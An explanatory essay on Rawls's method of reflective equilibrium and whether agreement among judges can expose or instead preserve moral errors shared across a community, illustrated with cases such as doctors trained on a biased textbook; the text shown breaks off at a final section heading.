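# Reflective equilibrium and collective moral error: when agreement among judges corrects mistakes and when it preserves them

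## Reflective equilibrium and the question of shared moral mistakes

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to believe about right and wrong. A person who follows it compares her moral judgments with general moral principles, looks for conflicts, and revises one or the other until they fit. The term also refers to the state she reaches when they do. The political philosopher John Rawls introduced the term in 1971, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Most philosophers who argue from examples to a principle are probably using it, even if they don't name it.

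Reflective equilibrium starts from what people already believe, which has led to a long dispute. Whole societies have calmly and confidently approved of practices that later generations found appalling. If everyone starts with the same mistake, it is far from obvious that adjusting their beliefs to fit together will reveal it.

### A small example

Suppose that Maria, a doctor, helps decide which patients receive scarce treatment. She believes that a hospital acts wrongly if it moves a patient down the list because of race or sex. She also believes that a hospital with one donor kidney may give it to a twenty-year-old rather than an eighty-year-old. To explain these judgments, she tries the principle that a hospital must never let a trait that patients did not choose decide who gets treatment. The principle fits her judgments about race and sex but contradicts her judgment about the kidney,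 since people don't choose their age.

Maria can remove the conflict by giving up her judgment about the kidney or by changing her principle. If she changes the principle, she needs a reason, or she has merely made an exception to suit herself. Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method after Rawls, gives a possible reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003). Everyone ages but people do not change race, so a rule that treats the young and the old differently, if a hospital applies it consistently over whole lifetimes, does not make some people worse off than others in the way that a racial rule does. Maria could therefore limit her principle to rules that create inequalities between whole lives. Daniels himself uses the example in the other direction. Many people start out convinced that age is as irrelevant as race, and the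 comparison leads some of them to accept rationing by age under certain conditions, a change he calls a moral surprise.

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a course handout on the method, sets out three ways Maria could choose between the two repairs: she can choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most plausible to her, or make the change that really is most plausible. Most of the trouble with shared mistakes comes from the difference between the last two options. If she goes by what seems plausible, she relies on her own sense of plausibility, which may contain the error. The third option gives her a standard outside her own judgment, but she has no method for telling when she has met it.

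### Judgments, principles, and two kinds of equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, which are moral judgments that a person makes with adequate information, a calm mind and no personal stake, and holds with confidence. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of his 1971 book, excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The remaining judgments are made in conditions where "the more common excuses and explanations for making a mistake do not obtain".

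These filters apply to the state of the person judging, not to the content of the judgment. As the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly and still be grossly and confidently wrong. Some philosophers would therefore also exclude any belief that lacks justification. Defenders of the method mostly refuse, because they think this would settle in advance what the reflection is supposed to settle. That seems a fair reply, but it means that a confident, well-informed prejudice can pass the filters.

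A principle is a general moral rule proposed to explain and organise many of a person's judgments, which are the moral beliefs she already holds. Judgments can be general too ("people ought to keep their promises"), so generality alone does not distinguish them from principles.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, Maria fits principles to the judgments she started with and makes only small corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, economics or the nature of persons, and she may give up any of her judgments. For example, she would have to consider utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It supports her view about the kidney fairly directly, since the younger patient probably has more years to gain. But it also makes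 the wrongness of racial preference depend on its effect on total well-being, which she may find hard to accept.

Her repaired principle also depends on a background theory, because it takes a single person's whole life as the unit of comparison. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, show how much an assumption of this kind can affect which principles we accept. Rawls took persons to be fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons are shallow and not very important, a view that favours utilitarian principles. If Parfit persuaded Maria, her reason for treating age differently from race might well weaken, although nothing about the patients would have changed.

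Rawls thought that moral philosophy should aim at the wide version. Wide reflection may transform a person's sense of justice, which narrow reflection leaves more or less as it was. He also doubted that anyone could complete wide reflection, since nobody can examine every possible principle and all the arguments for each. In practice people compare a handful of well-known views.

### Where the method came from

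The idea began in logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies rules of reasoning, including the rules of induction, which people use to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. He answered that people justify rules by adjusting rules and particular inferences to each other. They amend a rule when it yields an inference they refuse to accept, and they drop an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that Goodman admitted this was circular but considered the circularity virtuous.

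Critics soon raised a version of the shared-mistake problem against Goodman. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy, believing after a run of losses that a win has become more likely. The critics asked why fitting the way people actually reason should justify a rule, when people reason badly in such predictable ways. Daniels, in his 2003 entry, suggests that the more generous reading of Goodman involves a wider equilibrium, which includes the standards of good inference that logicians have worked out as well as everyday habits. A gambler can also correct his mistake by counting his money, but it is much less clear whether ethics has a comparable source of correction.

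Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, brought a similar idea into moral philosophy. He proposed looking for principles that match the judgments of "competent judges", people of normal intelligence who are informed, reasonable and sympathetic to the interests at stake. In his 1971 book he named the method "reflective equilibrium" and credited Goodman with a parallel account of logic. The distinction between narrow and wide is only implicit in that book, but Rawls made it explicit in his 1974 paper "The Independence of Moral Theory". In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, Daniels (1996) turned the wide version into a general account of how to choose between moral theories, with background theories as a distinct third element beside judgments and principles. According to the 2007 handout, this is probably not quite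 what Rawls had in mind, but it has become the standard reading.

### Three things that "agreement" can mean

In discussions of reflective equilibrium, "agreement" refers to at least three different relations, and arguments go wrong when they switch from one to another.

One person's judgments and principles *fit* when they support each other, as Maria's do. In *A Theory of Justice*, the method requires only this fit, and Rawls says that "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count".

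*Convergence* is the movement of different people towards the same view. Rawls assumed, without trying to prove it, that people in equilibrium would hold roughly the same principles, or would at least divide along a few traditional lines. He later described a "full" equilibrium, which is wide and in which everyone affirms the same conception of justice. Whether reflection produces convergence is partly an empirical question, and Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, introduce several attempts to study it with computer simulations.

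A principle can also have *acceptability to all*, meaning that everyone could accept it under fair conditions, whether or not anyone has yet. Rawls expresses this idea through the original position, an imagined choice in which people select principles of justice for their society without knowing whether they are rich or poor, whether they are talented, or what they want out of life. He says plainly that nobody ever enters into this agreement, and his claim is about what people in that position would choose.

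The British philosopher Bernard Williams confused reflective equilibrium with Rawls's original position when he complained that reflective equilibrium fails to deliver principles that everyone can accept. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the reply that Rawls gave that task to the original position.

Any of the three relations can hold without the others. A bigot's beliefs may fit together, and a town full of bigots may converge on the same principles, but neither fact gives any reason to think that the people they despise could accept those principles. Conversely, a principle that everyone could accept under fair conditions may have hardly any adherents today.

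### Errors that scatter and errors with a common cause

A collective moral error is a moral mistake that most members of a community make and that their usual checks do not reveal. These checks might include asking respected people, comparing similar cases, or consulting the law. The standard example is the past acceptance of slavery. Many who accepted it were informed and sincere, and the people they would normally have consulted accepted it too.

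The distinction between individual and shared errors matters more here than disagreement about how often such errors occur. Imagine that ten doctors each rank the same patients. One favors patients who remind him of his father, another is hard on smokers, and a third distrusts anyone who complains loudly. Because these leanings differ, a combined ranking will probably improve on most of the individual ones. Rawls relied on this effect in 1951, when he expected individual leanings to cancel out across many judges and many cases.

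Now suppose that all ten doctors learned from a textbook that understates how much pain women feel, so each of them ranks women too low. This is shared error, which has a common cause that pushes many judges the same way. Pooling the doctors' rankings does not remove it. Adding ten more doctors who read the same textbook would make the ranking look better supported without making it more accurate.

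Rawls knew that a whole group of judgments could be wrong together. He allowed that a principle might rightly overturn such a group, and hoped the judgments could then be traced to a false belief about the facts or to some narrow bias. But his filters work better against individual causes of error than against shared ones. His 1951 paper requires that a judge not gain from his decision "in any immediate and personal way". This excludes a man ruling on his own inheritance, but it does much less to exclude judges who all benefit from the way their society runs. Daniels lists self-interest, class background, cultural background and historical accident among the possible sources of moral judgments, and a group of calm, honest people can easily share most of these.

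### What counts as a mistake

So far "mistake" has gone without a definition, and philosophers do not agree on one. Two positions matter for what follows.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would agree to. For a realist, the doctors are wrong because their judgment fails to match a moral fact that does not depend on them. Everyone could therefore be mistaken, including people who had reflected for as long and as fairly as anyone could ask. Agreement is at best fallible evidence of the truth.

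Constructivism is the view that correct moral principles are those that suitable people would accept under suitable conditions. In Rawls's version, the principles that people would choose in the original position determine the moral facts, so a moral mistake is a departure from those principles. A whole community can still be wrong, because its actual consensus may differ from that hypothetical choice. But a constructivist cannot say that the choice itself, made under the right conditions, was mistaken, because there is no further moral fact to judge it against. Errors can occur only in specifying the conditions, namely who takes part and what they know. Rawls tests his description of those conditions partly against considered judgments, so an error common to those judgments might carry over into the description.

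Reflective equilibrium is compatible with both positions. Some of its defenders are realists who treat a well-reached equilibrium as evidence of moral truth, but Rawls did not make this claim.

On either view, something must prompt people to revise their beliefs. Maria noticed a problem because her own beliefs clashed. Suppose instead that every judgment the ten doctors hold gives women's pain less weight. A principle that gives it less weight fits them all, so the doctors reach a narrow equilibrium almost at once. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* quotes a line from the 1971 edition in which Rawls remarks that people may want to change their judgments once they see the principle behind them, even if it fits perfectly. A doctor who reads that a woman's pain counts for less might well recoil, presumably because of another belief she already holds, such as that pain is equally bad whoever feels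 it. But a community with a deep enough error may lack that belief, or may have a ready explanation of why it does not apply. What in the method could then reveal a mistake that all the judges make?

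## Rawls's 1951 test: agreement among competent judges

Rawls's first answer was to choose the judges carefully and then look for what they agree on. He gave it in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, twenty years before he named reflective equilibrium. There he asked whether a reasonable procedure can settle, at least sometimes, whose claim comes first when two people's interests conflict. He thought the objectivity of ethics depended on this question alone. In his view, ethics could be objective even if moral judgments come from emotions and moral codes differ around the world, so long as people have a reasonable way to test moral rules. He considered science objective in the same sense, because inductive logic gives people a reliable way to check its claims.

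Rawls picks out a class of people whose moral judgments deserve attention, selects the best of their judgments, and looks for principles that would reproduce them. He then applies four tests to those principles.

### Who counts as a competent judge

A competent judge has four traits. One is normal intelligence. Rawls required no more than that because he assumed that both ordinary and brilliant people have moral insight. Another is knowledge of how the world generally works and of the facts of the case at hand.

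The judge must also be reasonable, which Rawls describes as a set of habits. A reasonable person follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides of a moral question, and will reconsider his opinion when someone offers a new argument. He knows his own leanings and tries to allow for them, rather than concluding that prejudice will decide the matter whatever he does.

The last and most demanding trait is sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. Ideally the judge knows an interest from his own life. Nobody has lived every kind of life, so he has to imagine the interests he hasn't experienced. He must work out what an interest means to the people who have it, without using his own preferences as the measure, and care about it as much as if it were his own. A male doctor deciding who gets pain relief on a maternity ward, for example, would have to imagine going through each patient's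 labour himself.

These traits are abilities and habits, and none of them is a view on a moral question. Rawls wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow it. If "competent" meant "follows this principle", the argument would be circular, and anyone could support any principle by choosing judges who already agreed with it. He chose traits that generally help people gain knowledge and that people of any race or class can have. He contrasted this approach with ideologies, which reserve moral knowledge for a particular race, class or institution.

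The rule also restricts anyone who suspects that the judges share a prejudice. To disqualify them, she has to show that they lack one of the four traits, using evidence other than their verdicts, so she cannot cite the view she suspects.

### Which judgments count

Competent judges still judge badly in some circumstances, so Rawls accepts only judgments that meet seven conditions:

1. The judge is safe from the consequences. For example, nobody will punish him for deciding one way rather than the other.
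2. He does not stand to gain directly and personally from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one. Rawls excludes hypothetical cases.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. He feels certain of his verdict. Rawls calls this "certitude", to distinguish it from certainty, which is a relation between a claim and the evidence for it.
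6. The judgment is stable, which means that competent judges at other times and places have, by and large, decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judgment is intuitive, which means that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying moral principles.

A judge may spend weeks on the facts before making an intuitive judgment in this sense, and he may use a common-sense rule such as "promises ought to be kept". But he may not reason from the principles that Rawls later wants to test. Suppose a panel of convinced utilitarians settles a hundred disputes by calculating total well-being. Their verdicts will match utilitarianism perfectly, but the match will be no evidence for utilitarianism, because the panel used it to reach the verdicts.

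### Principles that reproduce the verdicts

Rawls calls the next step explication. An explication is a set of principles that any competent person could apply, intelligently and consistently and without relying on intuition, to reach the same verdict as the judges in each case. Suppose the judges have ruled on fifty disputes over food during a shortage, each time giving more to the hungrier claimant. "Divide food according to need" is an explication of those fifty verdicts. A fifty-first verdict favouring a well-fed claimant because of his rank would count against it. Rawls says an explication can fail in only two ways: by contradicting a considered judgment, or by giving no answer in a case the judges have decided. He also wants the principles to be few, simple and in ordinary language, since a separate rule for every case would achieve nothing.

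An explication makes no claim about why the judges decided as they did. They may have perceived moral facts or absorbed their attitudes from their upbringing. Rawls calls such questions interesting but irrelevant to his method. This is a problem for someone looking for shared errors, because an obvious complaint about a prejudice, that people hold it only because of how they grew up, has no force at this stage.

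### Four tests of a principle

Rawls treats explication as a likely way of finding reasonable principles, which still need justifying. One reason he gives for accepting principles that reproduce the considered judgments of competent judges is that they are more likely to capture moral insight, if it exists, than principles one person invents. He thinks this partly because he expects individual leanings to cancel out across many judges and varied cases.

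Rawls does not say how individual biases cancel out, but the rest of his procedure suggests two mechanisms. First, a judge who favours tall claimants will disagree with his colleagues in many cases where claimants differ in height, so his verdicts in those cases will fail the stability condition and be excluded. Second, if a few odd verdicts survive, a principle that accommodated them would need a special clause, and Rawls's preference for simplicity counts against adding one. The mechanism can't be averaging, because an explication has to match verdicts one by one.

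Both mechanisms work only if few judges share the bias. If every judge favours tall claimants, their verdicts are stable, and "give some preference to height" is a simple principle that covers many cases. The variety of cases doesn't help, because the judges bring the same bias to all of them. Rawls's procedure would then build that bias into the principles.

In the second test, competent judges freely discuss and criticise a principle, and each compares it with his own considered judgments. Rawls hoped that some principles would gradually win people over without pressure. The third test is whether the principle can settle disputed and new cases in a way that all or nearly all competent judges find acceptable. His example is punishment, which had long troubled people. He compares a principle that passes this test to a scientific theory that predicts previously unknown facts.

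The fourth test is the one in which judges can revise their considered judgments to fit a principle. When a principle conflicts with some of those judgments, it passes if the judges come to feel, on reflection, that the judgments were mistaken and the principle is right. Rawls's example is that people often condemn someone for a characteristic he would have had even if he had chosen otherwise. He gives no particular case, but an anxious temperament could be one. Such blame conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for a characteristic of this kind. According to Rawls, when someone points out the conflict, people frequently decide that they were wrong to blame and keep the rule.

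This is an answer to the problem of shared error, since it applies even if every judge has been blaming people in this way. The rule can override those judgments because other judgments support it. For example, the same judges presumably excuse a man who misses an appointment because he has collapsed in the street, and the rule explains why. Rawls does not require us to find the false belief or bias behind the mistaken judgments.

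However, the result depends on what the judges feel when they compare the principle with their verdicts. They could also decide that the principle needs an exception. A principle that conflicts with a few of their judgments can be supported by all the others, but if most of their beliefs share an error, the rest may not be enough to support a principle against it.

### A prejudice that all the judges share

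Suppose that nine of the ten doctors whose textbook understates how much pain women feel rank women too low for treatment, and the tenth objects. Stability only has to hold "by and large", so the nine doctors' verdicts presumably stay in and the tenth doctor's drop out. Rawls requires stability because it seems unreasonable to trust a judgment when competent people disagree about it. That makes sense if disagreement is a sign of confusion, but here the tenth doctor's objection is the group's best evidence of a mistake, and Rawls would discard it before anyone looked for principles.

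If five of the ten doctors object, neither side's verdicts are stable, so no ranking of women's pain counts as a considered judgment. The principles then have to come from cases on which all ten agree, such as those of male patients, whom they rank by how much they suffer. Someone can apply the principle of ranking patients by suffering to the disputed cases, as in Rawls's third test, and see whether the doctors accept the result. So the procedure looks fairly good at dealing with a prejudice that has already become controversial, but it does much worse while nearly everyone still shares the prejudice.

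The stability condition also covers judges at other times and places, which helps against local prejudices. Doctors elsewhere who trained on a better textbook would break the agreement, but the disagreement would not show which side is wrong. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, illustrates the problem with the Athenians under Pericles, whose moral principles allowed and even required class distinctions. Alican points out that dismissing them as incompetent judges because their outlook repels us would break Rawls's own rule against defining competence by opinions. If some Athenians do qualify, their disagreement with modern judges makes the verdicts of both sides unstable. The test then excludes both a modern judge's rejection of class privilege and an Athenian's belief in it.

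Alican concludes that the procedure may justify only, or mostly, what people already widely accept. He suggests that Rawls could present it as a method for a community of sufficiently like-minded people. That would make agreement easier to reach, but like-minded people are also more likely to share their mistakes. Rawls had already argued that competent people's considered judgments may have something in common even though moral codes vary, and that the only way to find out is to propose principles and test them. That seems right, but what the judgments have in common could include any prejudice that most societies have shared.

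The certitude condition makes things harder for dissenters too. The nine doctors feel sure, and a textbook supports them. The tenth has only noticed that her patients seem worse off than their charts suggest, and she may well hesitate. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, quote a historical version of this worry from the philosopher de Maagt, that when people commonly regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who judged otherwise might have been unsure. The same thing can happen within one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, but without much confidence. If he sets aside his hesitant judgments, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind.

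The ban on consciously applying principles probably has a similar effect. If the tenth doctor objects because she has worked out that equal pain deserves equal relief, her verdict is not intuitive and does not count, while the other nine doctors' verdicts count because they have never thought about the question. She can still propose her principle and put it through the four tests, but her verdicts can't be evidence for it.

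Two other requirements help her. The fair-hearing condition means that the women on the ward must have a chance to explain how much pain they are in. A competent judge must also have sympathetic knowledge, so each doctor has to consider that pain as if it were his own. A doctor who honestly listened and sympathized in this way would probably start to doubt the textbook.

How much this helps depends on how strictly we read the requirements. On a loose reading, a doctor could listen politely, imagine women's pain as the textbook describes it, and count as competent. On a strict reading, he and the other eight fail, leaving a panel of one. The strict reading seems closer to what Rawls wrote, because the judge has to find out what an interest means to the people who have it. It also need not break his rule about opinions, since we could test the doctors by asking them to predict the pain scores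 that patients give themselves. Doctors who consistently guess too low for women lack sympathetic knowledge, whatever they think about who should get treatment.

This check works because the doctors have made a mistake about a fact. The historical wrong that Rawls tests with his own procedure also involved a factual mistake. The Inquisition justified persecuting heretics by claiming that their teaching caused other people to be damned. One of the principles Rawls proposes as an explication allows a person to deny one claim for the sake of another only if there is good evidence that the two conflict. The inquisitors had no such evidence, so he calls their proceedings unjust. But he picked freedom of thought as an example because it seemed to be a well-established result of discussion among moralists and jurists. The case therefore can't show that his procedure would have exposed the error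 while most people still accepted it.

A prejudice with no factual mistake behind it would be harder to catch. A doctor might predict women's pain scores accurately but think their pain matters less. Of the four traits, he clearly lacks only sympathetic knowledge, since he does not weigh women's pain as he would weigh his own. It may be hard to establish this without pointing to his verdicts.

### Judges with a stake in the answer

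People who suffer from a prejudice are often the first to notice it, and they also have an interest in ending it. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, two philosophers at Princeton, used this in 2010 to object to the later version of the filter in *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls sets aside judgments made when we stand to gain from the answer. They consider the judgment that a person of color should not receive lesser consideration because of being a person of color. For a person of color, this is heavily bound up with her own interests, so it seems that she should leave it out. Kelly and McGrath think that she would be making a mistake if she did. She has very good justification for believing it, and it would be reasonable for her to give it a great deal of weight. (They have a broader argument against reflective equilibrium, about starting judgments that deserve no credence at all, which does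 not depend on this one.)

Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, replies that she can leave the judgment out, because principles that fit her other judgments will entail it anyway. Suppose she thinks that a university was wrong to fire Sally for her height, David for his weight and John-Peter for his tattoo, when their jobs did not depend on any of these. She has less of a stake in those cases, and the principles she finds to cover all three will also forbid firing people for the colour of their skin.

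Edward's solution may work for someone who already sees that race is irrelevant to the job, but it is much less convincing for a community with a shared prejudice. Each of his examples states that the job does not depend on the trait. People in a racist society may accept all three verdicts, agree that employers should ignore irrelevant traits, and still discriminate because they believe race is relevant. They need someone to tell them it isn't, but Edward's solution excludes that judgment when it comes from the people most likely to offer it. In a note, Edward raises the related worry that some groups have faced so much prejudice that they may need explicit rules against discriminating against them. Rawls's philosophy seems to him unsuited to this kind of historical sensitivity.

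Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer Kelly and McGrath differently. They think the objection rests on an uncharitable reading of Rawls. On their reading, a person should ask whether she would still accept the judgment if it did not affect her, and should exclude it only if she holds it purely because of her own interests. She would then usually keep the judgment about race.

But they would rather drop the filter altogether. Someone who thinks "I am being treated unfairly here" can't know before reflecting whether her judgment rests only on self-interest. If it does, she can correct it only by including it in the reflection. They make a similar point about emotion, since anger can alert people to an injustice they don't yet have the concepts to describe. They grant that a filter saves time and removes some obvious sources of bias, but they think people can weigh bias during reflection instead of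 excluding judgments beforehand.

This seems the better policy for finding shared errors. White people also have a stake in whether people of color receive lesser consideration, since they may get the jobs and places that others lose. If everyone applied the rule about interests evenly, hardly anyone could judge the question. But people probably apply it unevenly, because those who lose from a practice have an obvious interest in it, while those who gain may never think of themselves as having one.

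The 1951 wording is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns only direct and personal gain from a particular case. A woman doctor ruling on another woman's pain relief would normally qualify as a judge. The patient could not judge her own case, but the doctor would have to hear from her before deciding.

### What Rawls dropped and what he kept

Rechnitzer and Schmidt note that from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) onwards, Rawls no longer explicitly requires the person judging to be a competent judge. The conditions they list are calm, confidence (or at least constancy over time), no personal stake and a wish to judge correctly. They do not list agreement with judges at other times and places, or a fair hearing for everyone concerned. Rawls also widened the range of judgments that count, from verdicts on real cases in 1951 to considered judgments at every level of generality by 1974,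 including abstract conditions on moral theories.

These changes have mixed effects on shared error. Disagreement from other people no longer excludes a dissenter's judgment. But Rawls still preferred confident judgments, and he no longer explicitly required sympathetic knowledge and a fair hearing, the parts of the 1951 procedure most likely to expose a prejudice.

Rawls also kept the idea behind his fourth test and gave it a much larger role. In 1951 the judges' verdicts were mainly data for principles to reproduce, and a principle could overturn some of them only after passing the other three tests. In the later method, principles and judgments can each be revised in light of the other from the start. Even the judgments Rawls called fixed points were provisional. His example, in a later book, was Lincoln's remark that "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong". That judgment would have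 had trouble meeting the 1951 stability condition, because many informed and sincere people at other times and places accepted slavery.

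## The case that wide reflective equilibrium corrects shared errors

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium think that a community can find its own moral mistakes if it reflects widely enough. They concede that narrow equilibrium, which only fits principles to existing judgments, is not enough. Daniels (1980), in *Reflective Equilibrium and Archimedean Points*, writes that narrow equilibrium puts "inadequate pressure" on people to revise their considered judgments.

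Rawls compared the search for moral principles to writing a grammar. A linguist asks native speakers which sentences sound right and looks for rules that match most of their answers. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, explains why this works for language. People use a language to communicate, so its rules can't be badly out of line with what its speakers think is correct. A single speaker can make a mistake, but a "mistake" that all speakers make is part of how the language works. In morality, by contrast, nearly everyone in a society can approve of slavery and be wrong. Daniels (2010), in *On some methods of ethics and linguistics*, therefore holds that moral philosophers must choose between rival moral conceptions as well as describe the one a person has.

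Mikhail (2011) points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that Rawls's account of wide equilibrium is partly psychological, while Daniels's is deliberately not. In 1974 Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology". The claim that wide reflection corrects errors therefore owes more to Daniels and later defenders than to Rawls.

### A belief about who can rule

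Suppose the people of a valley govern the families in the hills above it. Everyone in the valley believes that hill people are naturally unfit to rule themselves, and that the valley council is therefore right to run their affairs. Many hill people have come to believe this too. The valley people otherwise have decent moral views. They are proud of their ancestors, who threw out a foreign prince because he claimed to know their interests better than they did.

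One way to overturn the belief is to find a better-supported principle that conflicts with it. Suppose the principle is that no adult should have to obey laws he had no say in making. This explains why the prince was wrong, and why foolish or illiterate valley people still get a vote. It also implies that the council's rule over the hills is wrong. In wide equilibrium, valley people may keep the principle and give up their judgment about the hills, however sure of it they were.

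Carl Knight, a political philosopher who defends the method, would make this easier by dropping the rule that only confident judgments count. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes two principles that each give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone hesitantly accepts all ten of the first principle's verdicts. She accepts only one of the second's, but is certain of it. If she has to ignore her hesitant judgments, she has to prefer the second principle, because only that one matches a judgment she can count. Knight finds this bizarre, since many weak judgments might outweigh a single strong one. Some valley people may be in her position, with one firm conviction about hill people and many small misgivings about how the council treats them.

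However, valley people can easily avoid the conflict by amending the principle to cover only adults who are capable of ruling themselves. The amended principle still condemns the prince and still protects foolish valley voters, whom everyone regards as capable by nature, so it fits all their judgments. Knight's version may even help them do this, because he lets people build hybrid theories from the parts they find attractive and keep some judgments that an otherwise good theory contradicts. If a critic demands a reason for the exception, valley people can answer that hill people can't rule themselves. This route can therefore correct their error only if they already accept that hill people are capable.

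Whether hill people can manage their own affairs is partly a question of fact, so the judgment could also be overturned by showing that it rests on a false factual belief. Knight does not count a judgment based on a factual error as a considered judgment. Suppose a surveyor finds hill villages sharing out water, settling boundary disputes and storing grain for bad years, all without the council's help. Anyone who accepts her report, and who supported the council only because he thought hill people incapable of managing their own affairs, no longer has a reason to support it.

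This is probably the most promising route, because people who disagree about justice can still agree about how much grain is in a barn. But valley people would have to accept a test of fitness that hill people could pass. If they think good government means doing what the council would do, they will treat every difference as a failure. A village that leaves a pasture ungrazed will look incompetent, even if it is saving the grass for a dry year. The council's rule also prevents hill people from producing evidence, since they can't show that they would run a court well if the law forbids them to hold one. And some valley people may accept the surveyor's report and then defend the council on grounds of tradition or security, in which case their view never depended on the factual belief.

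### Explaining the belief as bias

A theory about how people acquire their beliefs can undermine a judgment without contradicting it. Suppose historians find that rulers nearly everywhere come to think their subjects incapable of ruling themselves, whatever the subjects are like. Valley people who rule hill people would then be confident that the hill people can't rule themselves whether or not it was true, so their confidence would be poor evidence.

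The philosopher Folke Tersman used this kind of reasoning to defend the method against Peter Singer, a utilitarian who thinks it gives our moral judgments too much weight. Singer discussed why people commonly judge it wrong to push a large person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, though many would divert the trolley so that it killed someone else. Drawing on brain-scanning experiments, he argued that the footbridge case provokes an emotional response that evolved when killing happened at close quarters. He thought this difference between the cases had no moral importance. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tersman replied that someone convinced by Singer's argument can use it within wide reflective equilibrium. She can either stop treating such judgments as considered or include them and revise them in light of Singer's theory.

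Knight expects people to look for explanations of this kind. They should compare their views with those of people inside and outside their own society, and try to explain the differences. They should also take account of theories that link moral beliefs to upbringing. He thinks someone who holds a judgment merely because of outmoded views on religion or sex will probably realise this and reject the judgment.

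The valley people would have to accept that the historians' theory applies to them as well as to the prince. Even then, the theory would only remove a reason for trusting their belief. Rulers who always think their subjects incapable might occasionally be right, so the theory works best alongside the surveyor's evidence.

Knowing about a bias may not be enough to remove it either. The same encyclopedia entry cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. According to the entry, psychology would address this by alerting people to these effects so that they could compensate. That seems reasonable for order effects, since anyone can reorder the cases and judge them again, but people can't redo their upbringing to see how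 it shaped their judgments.

Avoiding moral judgments would not solve the problem. The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted people to choose moral principles based on desires that had survived full exposure to facts and logic. In his earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels replies that society shapes desires as well as judgments, and that facts and logic alone cannot remove its influence. He prefers a method that openly exposes possible sources of bias to criticism. This is a good reply to Brandt, but it shows only that Brandt's method has the same weakness.

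### The independence constraint

A background theory can't check a judgment if people believe the theory because of that judgment. Suppose valley scholars teach that some peoples are born to rule and others to obey, and cite as evidence their judgment that the hill people need ruling. Their theory makes the valley's principles seem better supported without giving anyone a further reason to accept them.

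Daniels's independence constraint excludes this kind of support. It requires background theories to support a principle on grounds other than the judgments that the principle was built to fit. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Knight illustrates it with an argument that goes wrong in a less obvious way:

1. I am convinced that no one should be very badly off, so I adopt the principle that justice requires this.
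2. I claim extra support from luck egalitarianism, the view that no one should be badly off except through their own genuine choice.
3. I add hard determinism, which in this argument means that no one is responsible for their choices. If both theories are true, no one should be badly off at all, so my principle follows.
4. When someone asks why I accept hard determinism, I answer that no one should be very badly off.

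Hard determinism and luck egalitarianism seem to confirm my principle, but I have used my original conviction twice. Without it I would have no basis for hard determinism, and luck egalitarianism alone would permit people to be very badly off if they had chosen badly. Knight therefore requires that no judgment support both a principle and a background theory. Daniels words his requirement more loosely, asking for grounds that are "to some degree independent".

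Daniels argued that Rawls's theory of justice passes this test, because Rawls's views about persons and the role of morality do not merely restate his judgments about justice. Daniels is more cautious in the notes to his 1980 article. Rawls thought that even the choice between theories of personal identity depends partly on how well they fit the rest of moral theory, which makes it harder to treat such a theory as an independent check. Daniels presumes that general social theory is independent of our considered moral judgments. If so, the historians' theory about rulers is a better check than a theory about the nature of hill people.

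The philosopher D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to hold back some judgments when fitting their principles, so that they can bring them in later as apparently fresh support. Knight replies that Haslett misunderstands the constraint. A judgment that supports a principle has to count at that stage, and nobody may then reuse it to support a background theory. If the theory has no other support, it remains unsupported. This seems right, although people may still disagree about which judgments support which theory.

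Michael DePaul, who developed the most permissive version of the method, thought the constraint was unnecessary. He argued that someone who invents background beliefs to suit her moral judgments isn't following the method. The encyclopedia entry answers that the main worry is accidental agreement, not deliberate cheating. A principle might happen to match our judgments, as a scientific generalisation can match the observations so far without being a law. Scientists can expose such a generalisation by showing that it doesn't fit related theories, and Daniels wanted background theories to test moral principles in a similar way. DePaul suggested that considering enough cases would work just as well. That may be true of accidental matches, but it doesn't help with a prejudice that people bring to every case. Valley people could consider a thousand disputes between the valley and the hills and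 decide all of them with the same prejudice.

More seriously, the constraint only stops people from using one judgment twice. They can still use two judgments that have the same cause. The valley scholars could drop their appeal to the hill people and support their theory with beliefs about servants, foreigners and women. These are different judgments, so the scholars would satisfy the constraint. But if they learned all of them from the same parents and schools, an error in one makes an error in the others more likely. The agreement among each scholar's beliefs would then be like the agreement among the ten doctors with the same textbook.

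### Changing one's mind wholesale

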